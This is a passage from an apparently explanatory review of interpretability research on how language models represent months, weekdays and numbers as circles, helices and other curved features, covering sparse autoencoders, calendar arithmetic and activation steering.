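where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur in the same stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. If the ratio for two months depends only on the time between them, the months' part of this matrix is circulant and the months must follow cosine and sine patterns.

In Wikipedia text, Karkada and colleagues found that this is approximately true, and that the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with time. For many evenly spaced words, their theory gives the pattern with n cycles a year an amplitude proportional to

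√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. The amplitude shrinks as n grows, so the largest pattern is the one with a single cycle, which is the circle. With σ = 1, the pattern with two cycles is about half as large. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of a language model.

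They also deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the matrix, which covered 25,000 words, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) The dot products between the month vectors closely matched the deleted statistics.

Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the reverse. In their model, the probability of word i at time of year t is

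P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where tᵢ is the word's own season and g is a bump centred on it. Averaging over the year makes the association between any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their seasons. With N such words, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes the result when N is large. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

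*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry. It recovers the circle of months as one case and the circle of fifths, in embeddings of musical chords, as another.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes shapes like these in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) as mirroring the structure of the world. The theory of Karkada and colleagues supports a narrower claim, that the shapes mirror the distribution of words in text. The two structures largely match for the months of the year, because people write about skiing in winter.

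The theory applies to fixed word vectors, whereas a language model's activation for a word depends on its context. Karkada and colleagues show this with the word "May". When the prompt makes clear that it means the month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. They say that no theory yet explains this effect.

### Compression and calculation

Networks trained on a different task also learn the circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. The network had to compress each list into far fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. With 1,000 numbers, it arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they usually appear with.

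Each word has a vector wᵢ, and the network's estimate of whether word i is present is

max(0, ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + the sum over j ≠ i of (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, and bᵢ is a learned constant. Researchers usually treat the middle term as interference, noise that a network should keep small. Prieto and colleagues point out that interference helps when words are correlated. If "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually the right adjustment. If every month is present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, just as they do in an average.

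Sharing directions this way also requires smaller weights. Storing d words separately takes a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them into an m-dimensional space takes only m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared arrangement.

The circle disappeared when the network had more dimensions. A simpler test used 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. The network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10, and in perpendicular directions when it had 12. In the Wikipedia network, the months stopped forming a circle at a size where the Roman numerals still had an ordered structure.

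In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, the circle remains even when the embedding has as many dimensions as there are words. The results differ because word embeddings are trained to reproduce the associations between words, which are circular regardless of the number of dimensions, whereas the autoencoder is trained to reproduce the words themselves and uses their associations only to fit them into fewer dimensions. Language models are trained on a different task, predicting the next token, so neither result establishes how much their circles depend on a limited number of dimensions.

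Circles can form even without correlation. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers on a cycle, as on a clock face. They showed each pair of numbers only once, so no pair was correlated, but the network still learned circles. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the subspace that held the relevant sines and cosines, and to 3% when they removed that subspace. They call features like these value-coding, because the network represents a quantity needed for a calculation.

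A circle in a language model could therefore reflect correlations in text, a need to calculate, or both. Correlation seems the better explanation in GPT-2, because the model has circles for days and months but fails at calendar arithmetic. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) acknowledges that the weekday circle is real and that correlations can produce such circles, but questions whether positions between the days mean anything.

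### Why sparse autoencoders break circles into pieces

Engels and colleagues had to reassemble each circle from many dictionary vectors, and later work suggests that this is typical. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curved shape. In capture, the same small group of vectors is active for every point and spans the space that contains the shape. In shattering, almost separate groups of vectors represent different parts of the shape. In dilution, many vectors overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

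All three outcomes appeared in artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes. The outcome depended on how many vectors the autoencoder could use at once. It shattered the shapes when it could use few, captured them best at an intermediate number, and diluted them when it could use many.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, they added dictionary vectors one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Days of the week lay on a circle and years on a helix, but the autoencoders showed dilution, needing far more vectors than these shapes have dimensions. Individual vectors tended to respond to one region of the shape, such as a particular day. To represent years, most autoencoders learned some vectors that responded to a particular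 final digit and others that carried information about the decade.

So a researcher who examines one dictionary vector at a time could find "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" without noticing the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why steering with a single dictionary vector often works badly. Such a vector points towards one part of the curve, so adding more of it can push the activation off the curve instead of along it.

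They disagree with Engels and colleagues about how to find the vectors that belong together. For colours, days and temperature, they took the three most useful vectors for each concept and tested five measures of similarity. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three groups. The two measures that worked best were based on which vectors are active together. One was the probability that a vector is active given that another is. The other was an Ising model, from physics, which estimates how strongly two vectors promote or suppress each other's activity after accounting for the other vectors. It can link vectors that share a circle even if they are never active together, because it also picks up pairs that exclude each other unusually often.

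The two findings may be compatible. Suppose seven dictionary vectors represent the seven days, with the similarities from the worked example. Monday and Thursday have a similarity of 0, so comparing them directly would not group them. But the algorithm that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral links each vector to its two nearest neighbours. Neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.6, above the cut-off of 0.5, so the links connect all seven days into one cluster. With a cut-off of 0.7, each day would be in its own cluster. In practice, Engels and colleagues likewise could recover the weekday cluster only at intermediate cut-offs.

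The test by Bhalla and colleagues used only three vectors per concept, too few to form a chain around the week. Monday, Wednesday and Friday, for example, have pairwise similarities of only 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Even with more vectors, chaining would fail if the autoencoder left a gap between neighbouring ones. In that case, measures of joint activity could help.

The Ising method also worked without labels. In one of the Llama autoencoders, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and unexpectedly one for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of regrouping a workaround, because many dictionary vectors respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups.

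## Whether models calculate with the circle

GPT-2 stores days in a circle but fails at calendar arithmetic, which shows that a model can have the circle without using it to add days. To add with the circle, a model would take the angle of the starting day, add an angle for the number of days, and read off the day at the new angle.

Small networks can learn to do this. For any two angles A and B,

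cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

so a network that has the sines and cosines of both inputs needs only a few multiplications to find the position of the answer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) recounts how researchers found this "Clock" algorithm in small transformers trained on modular addition, where totals wrap around as on a clock face. Others then found a rival, the "Pizza" algorithm, in some of these networks. A language model trained on ordinary text might have learned either of them or something else.

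Engels and colleagues tested three language models on prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days give 49 prompts. The month version ("Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is") has 144. The researchers took each model's highest-scoring day or month as its answer and ignored all other words.

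| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

The models' mistakes don't show whether they calculate with the circle. Of Mistral's wrong answers, 13 of 18 for weekdays and 17 of 19 for months were exactly one step too early. Turning too little around the circle would produce this error, but so would counting the starting day as day one. Mistral also failed all seven prompts that asked for the day seven days later, where a full turn would return to the starting day. Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers were all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, whatever the question. Both models had only trivial accuracy on the same kind of sum written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

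### Writing a new day onto the circle

To find out whether Mistral and Llama use the circle at all, Engels and colleagues changed the day's position on it and checked whether the answer changed to match. They worked on the activation x at the token for the starting day. Let W be the matrix that projects x onto the top five principal components across the prompts. They fitted a second matrix P, which turns those five numbers into two, by minimising

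the sum over prompts of ‖PWx − c(j)‖², where c(j) = (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

and j is the number of the starting day. To replace that day with day k, they set the activation to

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c(k) − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, converts a point in the plane back into five components. As printed in the paper, the equation subtracts x̄ itself. That can't be right, because x̄ has thousands of coordinates and c(k) has two. The subtracted term must be PWx̄, the average's own position in the plane. With this correction, applying PW to x* gives exactly c(k), because WWᵀ and PP⁺ are both identity matrices.

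Everything outside the circle's plane now comes from the average. Each day is the starting day in 7 of the 49 prompts, so the average marks the token as a day of the week without favouring any particular day. If the rest of the original activation were kept, traces of the old day there could compete with Tuesday, the new day.

Engels and colleagues tried every possible replacement, 294 for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They compared the method with three others: replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, replacing only its top five principal components, and inserting only the average.

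In the early layers, writing a new point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than replacing the five components. The comparison with the five components is biased towards the circle, because replacing only those components leaves traces of the old day in the rest of the activation. Changing the day at its original position had much less effect from around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

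The researchers also tested points away from the circle in Mistral's layer 5, at 21 radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles. They concluded from the answers that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

The probe could have found a plane that suits these prompts but has little to do with how the model normally represents days. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the test in Mistral with the weekday plane they had found by clustering the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder trained on over a billion tokens of general text. They measured the logit (the raw score a model gives to a possible next token) of the original answer minus that of the new answer, so a more negative number means a more successful change.

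| Plane | Used at layer 8 | Same plane used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to principal components at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Sparse autoencoder plane from layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.58 makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. The fitted probe was slightly better at its own layer but useless two layers earlier, while the autoencoder's plane worked at both. This is good evidence that Mistral does these sums with the same weekday circle found in ordinary text.

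However, all of these interventions change the input to the calculation. If later layers read the starting day from the circle, moving the day will change the answer whether those layers rotate it, look the answer up in a table, or convert the day to a number and add.

Engels and colleagues also looked for a circle representing the answer. The top principal components at the last token in Mistral's layer 25 showed none. They then removed everything a regression could attribute to the starting day alone or the duration alone, and a clear circle of answers appeared in what was left. They suggested the models may use a Clock or Pizza algorithm. But the model has to produce a day of the week, so an answer circle could appear whichever method it used.

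### Adding in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model uses the same mechanism for days, hours and ordinary sums such as "6+8=".

The model struggled when the answer passed the end of the cycle, a first sign that it might not be calculating with the circle. On a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Feucht and colleagues used durations of up to two full cycles and numbered Monday and January as 1.

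| Task | Prompts | Accuracy without wrapping | Accuracy with wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98 | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Months | 288 | 100% | 55.0% |
| Hours (24-hour clock) | 1,152 | 100% | 60.6% |

This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the wrapping prompts also involve larger numbers. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave the same model the month prompts of Engels and colleagues and found 95% accuracy. Of those 144 prompts, 78 wrap around, so the model must have answered at least 71 of the 78 correctly. With the wording of Feucht and colleagues, it answered only about 52 of the same 78 combinations correctly. The difference could come from the wording or from the scoring, since Haim and McNamee counted only the twelve months as possible answers.

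To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace that holds one chosen quantity. Let the columns of R be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Swapping in the contents of the subspace from another prompt gives

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two prompts. Training adjusts R until the model's answer changes as if only the chosen quantity had changed. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. For each task they trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512.

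At the last token, just before the per-token network in layer 18, swapping only the starting month succeeded 93.4% of the time, and swapping only the duration succeeded 97.5% of the time. Just after that network, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the answer now succeeded 85.2% of the time. Results for weekdays and hours were similar. Together, these results place the main step of the calculation in this one network.

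Feucht and colleagues also repeated the circular probe of Engels and colleagues. It found the circle at the starting day or month throughout the model, but did not reliably find an answer circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues take this as evidence that layer 18 doesn't calculate with the month or weekday circle. But the probe could miss a circle at layer 18, because it searches only the top five principal components. In Mistral, the answer circle did not appear in those components until Engels and colleagues removed the effects of the inputs.

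Swapping answers between tasks is a better test. When Feucht and colleagues moved the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The swap worked at least 40% of the time in each of the three cyclic tasks. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers correctly on its own.

In the other direction, they moved the result of a month question into an ordinary sum. The model then produced the expected total more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Month questions with totals of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, even though both have the answer September. The two totals share one position on a circle of twelve months, so the model must hold something besides that position at this stage. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, the intervention still gave the right total 63%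 of the time. For example, "Twenty months after October" gave 30. Many of the model's mistakes therefore come from converting the total back to a month.

### Circles of numbers

Llama does use circles to add, but they are circles of numbers. A number n has a position on each of several circles, with the coordinates

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

where T is the circle's period. The periods that Feucht and colleagues found were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of 6 + 8. On the circle of period 5, the inputs are at 1 and 3 and the answer is at 4. On the circle of period 10, they are at 6 and 8 and the answer is at 4. Together with the longer periods, these positions identify 14.

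Feucht and colleagues traced this to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's per-token network. They selected neurons whose outputs lie largely within the answer subspace for ordinary addition. The same method found only neurons from this set for months and weekdays, and just one neuron outside it for hours. The table shows accuracy (%) after they set different neurons to zero. Durations in the cyclic tasks were at most one cycle.

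| Task | Unmodified | All but the 28 set to zero | Only the 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.84 | 89.80 | 40.82 | 14.29 |
| Months | 81.25 | 77.78 | 36.81 | 8.33 |
| Hours | 93.06 | 80.56 | 50.69 | 4.17 |
| Addition | 94.60 | 86.36 | 24.11 | 0.50 |

Zero ablation can do damage of its own, so the drop to 36.81% for months is hard to interpret alone. Ablating every neuron in this layer's network except the 28 gives stronger evidence, because the model still did nearly as well as before. Accuracy stayed above guessing without the 28, so other parts of the model probably do some of the calculation.

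Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the activation. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the duration. The formulas for cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) require products like these, so this part of the calculation resembles rotation around a circle, with periods such as 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12.

The direct test of the number circles gave less clear results. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on ordinary sums, then used them to write a new total into the model's activations on questions about days, months and hours. On average the answers moved to the intended targets, but only when the researchers multiplied each circle's natural radius by 10. Results also varied by prompt, with steering mostly failing for "Three months after January" but working for most targets with "Seven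 months after January". A tenfold radius puts the activation far outside its usual range, so the test shows that these directions can control the answer, but not that they do so at normal size. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

The results are also less consistent for weekdays than for months. When Feucht and colleagues moved totals between weekday questions and ordinary sums, the numbers matched only if Monday counted as 5. When they steered the model with the number circles, Saturday worked best as 0, which would make Monday 2. They suspect the model has no standard numbering for weekdays, and say they don't understand how it numbers them.

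### How far the results conflict

The experiments are mostly compatible because they examine different stages of the calculation. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token, mostly in early layers, while Feucht and colleagues followed the calculation at the last token around layer 18. Llama 3.1 could be reading August from the circle of months, converting it to 8, adding, and placing the answer back on the circle. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the start and end of this process but did not work out how 14 becomes February.

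The papers disagree over interpretation. Engels and colleagues call the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks and suggest a Clock or Pizza algorithm. But for months in Llama 3.1, the addition in layer 18 can't run on a circle of period 12, because the model still distinguishes 9 from 21 afterwards, and those numbers share a point on such a circle. For weekdays, the shared neurons also suggest that the addition doesn't run on the circle, but this evidence is weaker because the numbering is unexplained.

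Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models in which Engels and colleagues intervened, may also add in base 10. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit in both models, and adding 5 to a digit on its circle often changed the number accurately. Both models therefore have representations that base-10 addition could use, and Llama 3 is closely related to Llama 3.1. But no one seems to have moved totals between calendar questions and ordinary sums in either model, so how they add days is still unknown.

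### What this means for replacing a day with a mean

Averaging activations over all the days removes the information about which day it is, but a separate mean for each day or month can still be used to change a model's answer. Haim and McNamee averaged the activations at the starting month's token separately for each month. To change January to February, they added February's mean minus January's. This moved the answer towards the one for the new month when applied in roughly the first two-thirds of layers in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. In roughly the last third, they had to change the activations at the last token instead, using means over prompts grouped by the model's answer.

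They also replaced the direction of the starting month's activation with that of the new month's mean, while keeping the activation's original length. This had little effect in any layer, and they conclude that direction controls the answer only in late layers. The result is puzzling because RMSNorm removes length before each component receives the activation. It is also hard to reconcile with the edit by Engels and colleagues, which replaced nearly the whole activation with an average and still worked in early layers. The two groups used different versions of the models, and neither compared the two edits directly.

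Taking one mean for each answer can fail in the middle of the calculation. Suppose that at layer 18, half the prompts whose answer is September have a total of 9 and half have a total of 21. On the circle of period 10, these are at −36 and 36 degrees, so their average is at 0 degrees, the position of 10. On the circle of period 5, the average also points to the position of 10, but its length is only 0.31 of the radius. On the circle of period 2, the average is at the position of odd numbers because both totals are odd, which doesn't match 10. The mean for September therefore doesn't represent 9, 21 or any other total.

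This problem should disappear once the model has converted both totals to September. In Llama 3.1, the answer circle appears at layers 22 to 25 of 32, close to where Haim and McNamee's means for each answer begin to work.

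## Curved features that are not circles

A concept's values can also lie along an open curve, wind around a helix, or share one direction at different scales. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses one formula that covers circles, open curves and helices. If z is the value of a concept, such as a year, its part of the activation is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + u₃f₃(z) + …

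where each u is a direction and each f is a function of the value. For days on a flat circle, the functions are a cosine and a sine. Averaging a group of examples replaces each function with its average over the group. That is harmless for f(z) = z, because the average of several years is a year in the middle of them. For most other functions, the average of f(z) differs from f at the average z.

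For the open curve (z, z²) with z between −1 and 1, the middle of the curve is (0, 0), the average of the whole curve is (0, 1/3), and the midpoint of its two ends is (0, 1). A probe that reads only the first coordinate gives 0 for all three. But the midpoint of the ends has the same second coordinate as the ends themselves, so a later layer that uses that coordinate would respond as if the value were extreme.

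### A curve of predicted distributions

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found an open curve in Llama 3.2 1B and measured the effects of steering activations off it. Each prompt was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. With σ fixed at 100 and μ varied from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the activations traced a smooth, strongly bent curve.

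A linear classifier could tell the nine values of μ apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. However, a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 got worse at separating neighbouring values further along the curve, because the direction that separates neighbours keeps changing.

To steer the predicted mean from 300 to 500, the researchers took last-layer activations for μ = 300 and added half the difference between the class means for 700 and 300. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted distribution was far wider than the σ of 100 at both ends. Steering along a spline, a smooth curve fitted through the class means, kept the spread much closer to 100.

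The comparison favours the spline because its class means include the one for 500. An ordinary difference in means between 500 and 300 would have led to almost the same point. The failure came from interpolating between two distant means, not from averaging examples that share one value of μ.

Curvature alone doesn't explain why the distribution became wider. After the last layer, only RMSNorm and one matrix multiplication remain. Ignoring RMSNorm, the logits halfway along the line are the average of the logits at its ends. For two exact normal distributions with σ = 100, this average is

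−½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / 2σ² = −(x − 500)² / 2σ² − 2

The constant doesn't affect the probabilities, so this is exactly the normal distribution with mean 500 and σ = 100. Straight-line steering would have worked perfectly if the model's logits had followed the normal curve everywhere. RMSNorm can't easily explain the failure, because a midpoint is shorter, and dividing by its length enlarges the logits and narrows the distribution.

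The tails are a more likely cause. If the logits stop falling three standard deviations from the centre, the distributions at the two ends are only slightly too wide, with a standard deviation of about 120. But averaging their logits gives a standard deviation of about 230 at the halfway point, because each distribution's peak is averaged with the other's flat tail.

Wide predictions also occur without steering, so they don't prove that a steered activation is off-manifold. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the input's mean from 300 to 700 partway through. The model's predicted mean moved quickly, but the predicted distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Steering along the straight line may produce similar activations, which would be natural but have the wrong spread.

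The researchers also steered with the weights of their linear classifier. Using the difference between the weights for 700 and 300 again made the distribution too wide. Following a smooth path through the weights for all nine values kept the spread steady, but only between about 300 and 500.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers combine a line with several circles, like those that Llama 3.1 uses to add months. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* models the activation for a number a as

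h(a) = a·c₀ + the sum over T of [cos(2πa/T) c_T + sin(2πa/T) s_T], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where c₀ and each c_T and s_T are vectors fitted to the data. With a single circle, this is an ordinary helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360. The paper added 100 partly because we count in base 10. It fitted only numbers up to 99, since GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

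To test whether the helix captures what the model uses, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, then inserted a vector for the original number. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the original answer, as a percentage of the rise from inserting the real activation. Each percentage is from the method's best layer. "Principal components" keeps the top nine components of the real activation, and the polynomial also has nine terms.

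| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the real activation's effect. It still worked on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. On three of the other tasks, principal components did better, so the activations probably contain useful structure that the helix lacks.

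An average over a range of numbers keeps the line and loses most of the circles. For n consecutive numbers, the average on a circle of period T lies at the angle of the middle number, at a fraction

sin(πn/T) / (n sin(π/T))

of the circle's radius. A negative result puts the average on the opposite side of the circle.

| Numbers averaged | Position on the line | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 |
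|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 to 44 | 43 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.54 | −0.33 |
| 40 to 49 | 44.5 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 99 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean of the representations of 40 to 49 encodes their approximate size but not a last digit. The mean of 42, 43 and 44 is close to 43 on the line and the larger circles, but on the circle of period 2 it falls on the even side, because two of the three numbers are even. Subtracting the mean of small numbers from the mean of large ones gives a vector for "larger", which can't be used to select 43 rather than 44.

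The line seems to be less useful for addition than the circles. The circles alone had 82% of the real activation's effect, and adding the line raised this only to 86%. That four-point gain understates the line's contribution, because the circle with period 100 partly duplicates it. Over the numbers 0 to 99, the sine of that circle has a correlation of −0.78 with the number.

A second, more direct test fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For answers up to 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Over the numbers 0 to 99, even an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number, which is too large for exact arithmetic. The paper suggests that models use circles because circles tolerate such errors better.

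Some ordered concepts are much closer to a line. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) measured how many principal components were needed to represent several of them in three models. In the middle and late layers, one component held more than 90% of the variance for the depth of nested brackets and for the column position in a table. The size of a number needed four or five. Averaging over nearby bracket depths or columns should therefore lose less than averaging over numbers. However, the probe for bracket depth did not generalise reliably to new kinds of text.

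### Positions stored at different scales

A network can also store several values along the same direction by giving each a different scale. For example, it could store a sequence of three letters as a single number by counting each a as +1 and each b as −1, multiplying the first by 1, the second by 0.5 and the third by 0.25, and adding the results. From highest to lowest, the eight sequences are aaa (1.75), aab (1.25), aba (0.75), abb (0.25), baa (−0.25), bab (−0.75), bba (−1.25) and bbb (−1.75).

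The mean of the four sequences with a in second position is 0.5. The two sequences closest to it are aba and abb, which both have b in second position. A threshold can identify the first letter perfectly but the second with at most 75% accuracy, because sequences with a and b in second position alternate along the line.

The difference in means still works for editing. For the second position it is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and adding 1 to aba gives 1.75, which is aaa. But the vector's length now determines which position it edits. Adding 2 would change a b in the first position, and adding 0.5 would change one in the third. Researchers often scale a vector to length one and then try different strengths, which here would mix up the positions.

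Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found codes like this in small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store everything in a single vector (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*). The networks had to memorise up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them. Every network repeated at least 95% of sequences exactly.

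In an idealised form, the stored vector is

h = s₁e(i₁) + s₂e(i₂) + s₃e(i₃) + …

where e(i) is the vector for token i and the scale s shrinks with each position. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest scale, receives it back as its next input, and subtracts it, which leaves the next token as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

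The table shows how often (%) the network produced the edited sequence after each of three kinds of edit to a stored sequence. One swaps the contents of a separate linear subspace for each position, and another does the same for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The onion edit adds the new token's vector minus the old one's, multiplied by a learned scale for the position.

| Edit | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
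|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the two smallest networks, the researchers found no linear subspace that isolated a position. The same search succeeded in networks of the same size that had learned to repeat sequences without receiving their own outputs as input, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure. With 64 dimensions, the onion edit's success rate fell from 87% to 21% when the researchers held constant the settings that let the scale adapt to position.

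The onion edit also worked in the large networks, which have separate subspaces, so its success doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The failure of the other two edits is stronger evidence. The edit in the first row was also a harder test, because it changed about half the positions at once, while the other edits changed one token at a time.

The network probably uses an onion code because the code needs only 30 directions. Nine positions and 30 tokens make 270 combinations, too many for a 64-dimensional network to give each its own clearly separate direction.

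Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could also learn onion codes, since large language models too have far more features than dimensions, but they did not test any. RMSNorm would not prevent this, because it rescales the whole activation and so preserves the ratios between the scales. Aparin and Gaintseva's results on length don't rule out onion codes either, because they measured total length, while an onion code depends on the scale of each vector within a sum.

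### Distance along the curve

To steer halfway between two values, a researcher has to decide how to measure distance. Straight-line distance between activations ignores the shape of the feature. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives conditions under which distance along the curve matches distance between values of the concept.

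They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the number of days between two dates. Their first assumption is that each value z has its own direction φ(z), a vector of length 1 that changes continuously with z. Their second is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on distance:

φ(z)·φ(z′) = g(d²)

where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. Because the vectors have length 1,

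‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

for small d. The approximation uses g(0) = 1, since every vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself. A short step of size d in the concept therefore becomes a step of length √(−2g′(0))·d in the activations. Adding up many short steps gives

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

The factor that converts distance between values into length along the curve is the same everywhere, so a value halfway between two others is also halfway along the curve between them. On a circle of radius 1, where d is the angle between two points, their cosine similarity is cos d, which is approximately 1 − d²/2 for small d. Written as a function g of d², this gives g′(0) = −½ and a factor of 1. The arc between opposite points therefore has length π, while the straight line between them has length 2.

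Modell and colleagues tested this on the twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues had found in GPT-2. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured distance along the links. The years came out in almost perfect order (Spearman correlation above 0.99), but the distances did not match the number of years between them, because recent years were further apart. They then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. The differences between these values had a correlation of 0.99 with the distances along the links.

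On this scale, the point halfway along the curve between 1900 and 1999 is 1970, not 1950. So equal steps along a fitted curve are not necessarily equal steps in the concept as people usually measure it. The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, so its close fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

In an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns whole texts into vectors, dates fitted a yearly cycle well (correlation 0.97), while colours fitted a colour wheel less clearly. Measuring distance through neighbours can fail because one false link across a gap can make distant values look close. Modell and colleagues often had to remove such links by hand.

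Their plots also show that the loops for days and months in Mistral bend noticeably in a third dimension, so they are not flat circles. A two-dimensional plot hides this bend.

### Finding out which shape a feature has

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn the question into a comparison between candidate shapes. Each candidate specifies the distance d that should separate any two values. For a line, d is the difference between the values. For a circle with values from 0 to 1, it is

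d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ is the difference

which is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. For separate clusters, d is 0 for equal values and 1 for all others. The method then looks for a matrix W that projects the activations into a few dimensions, usually three, and minimises

the sum over pairs of (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

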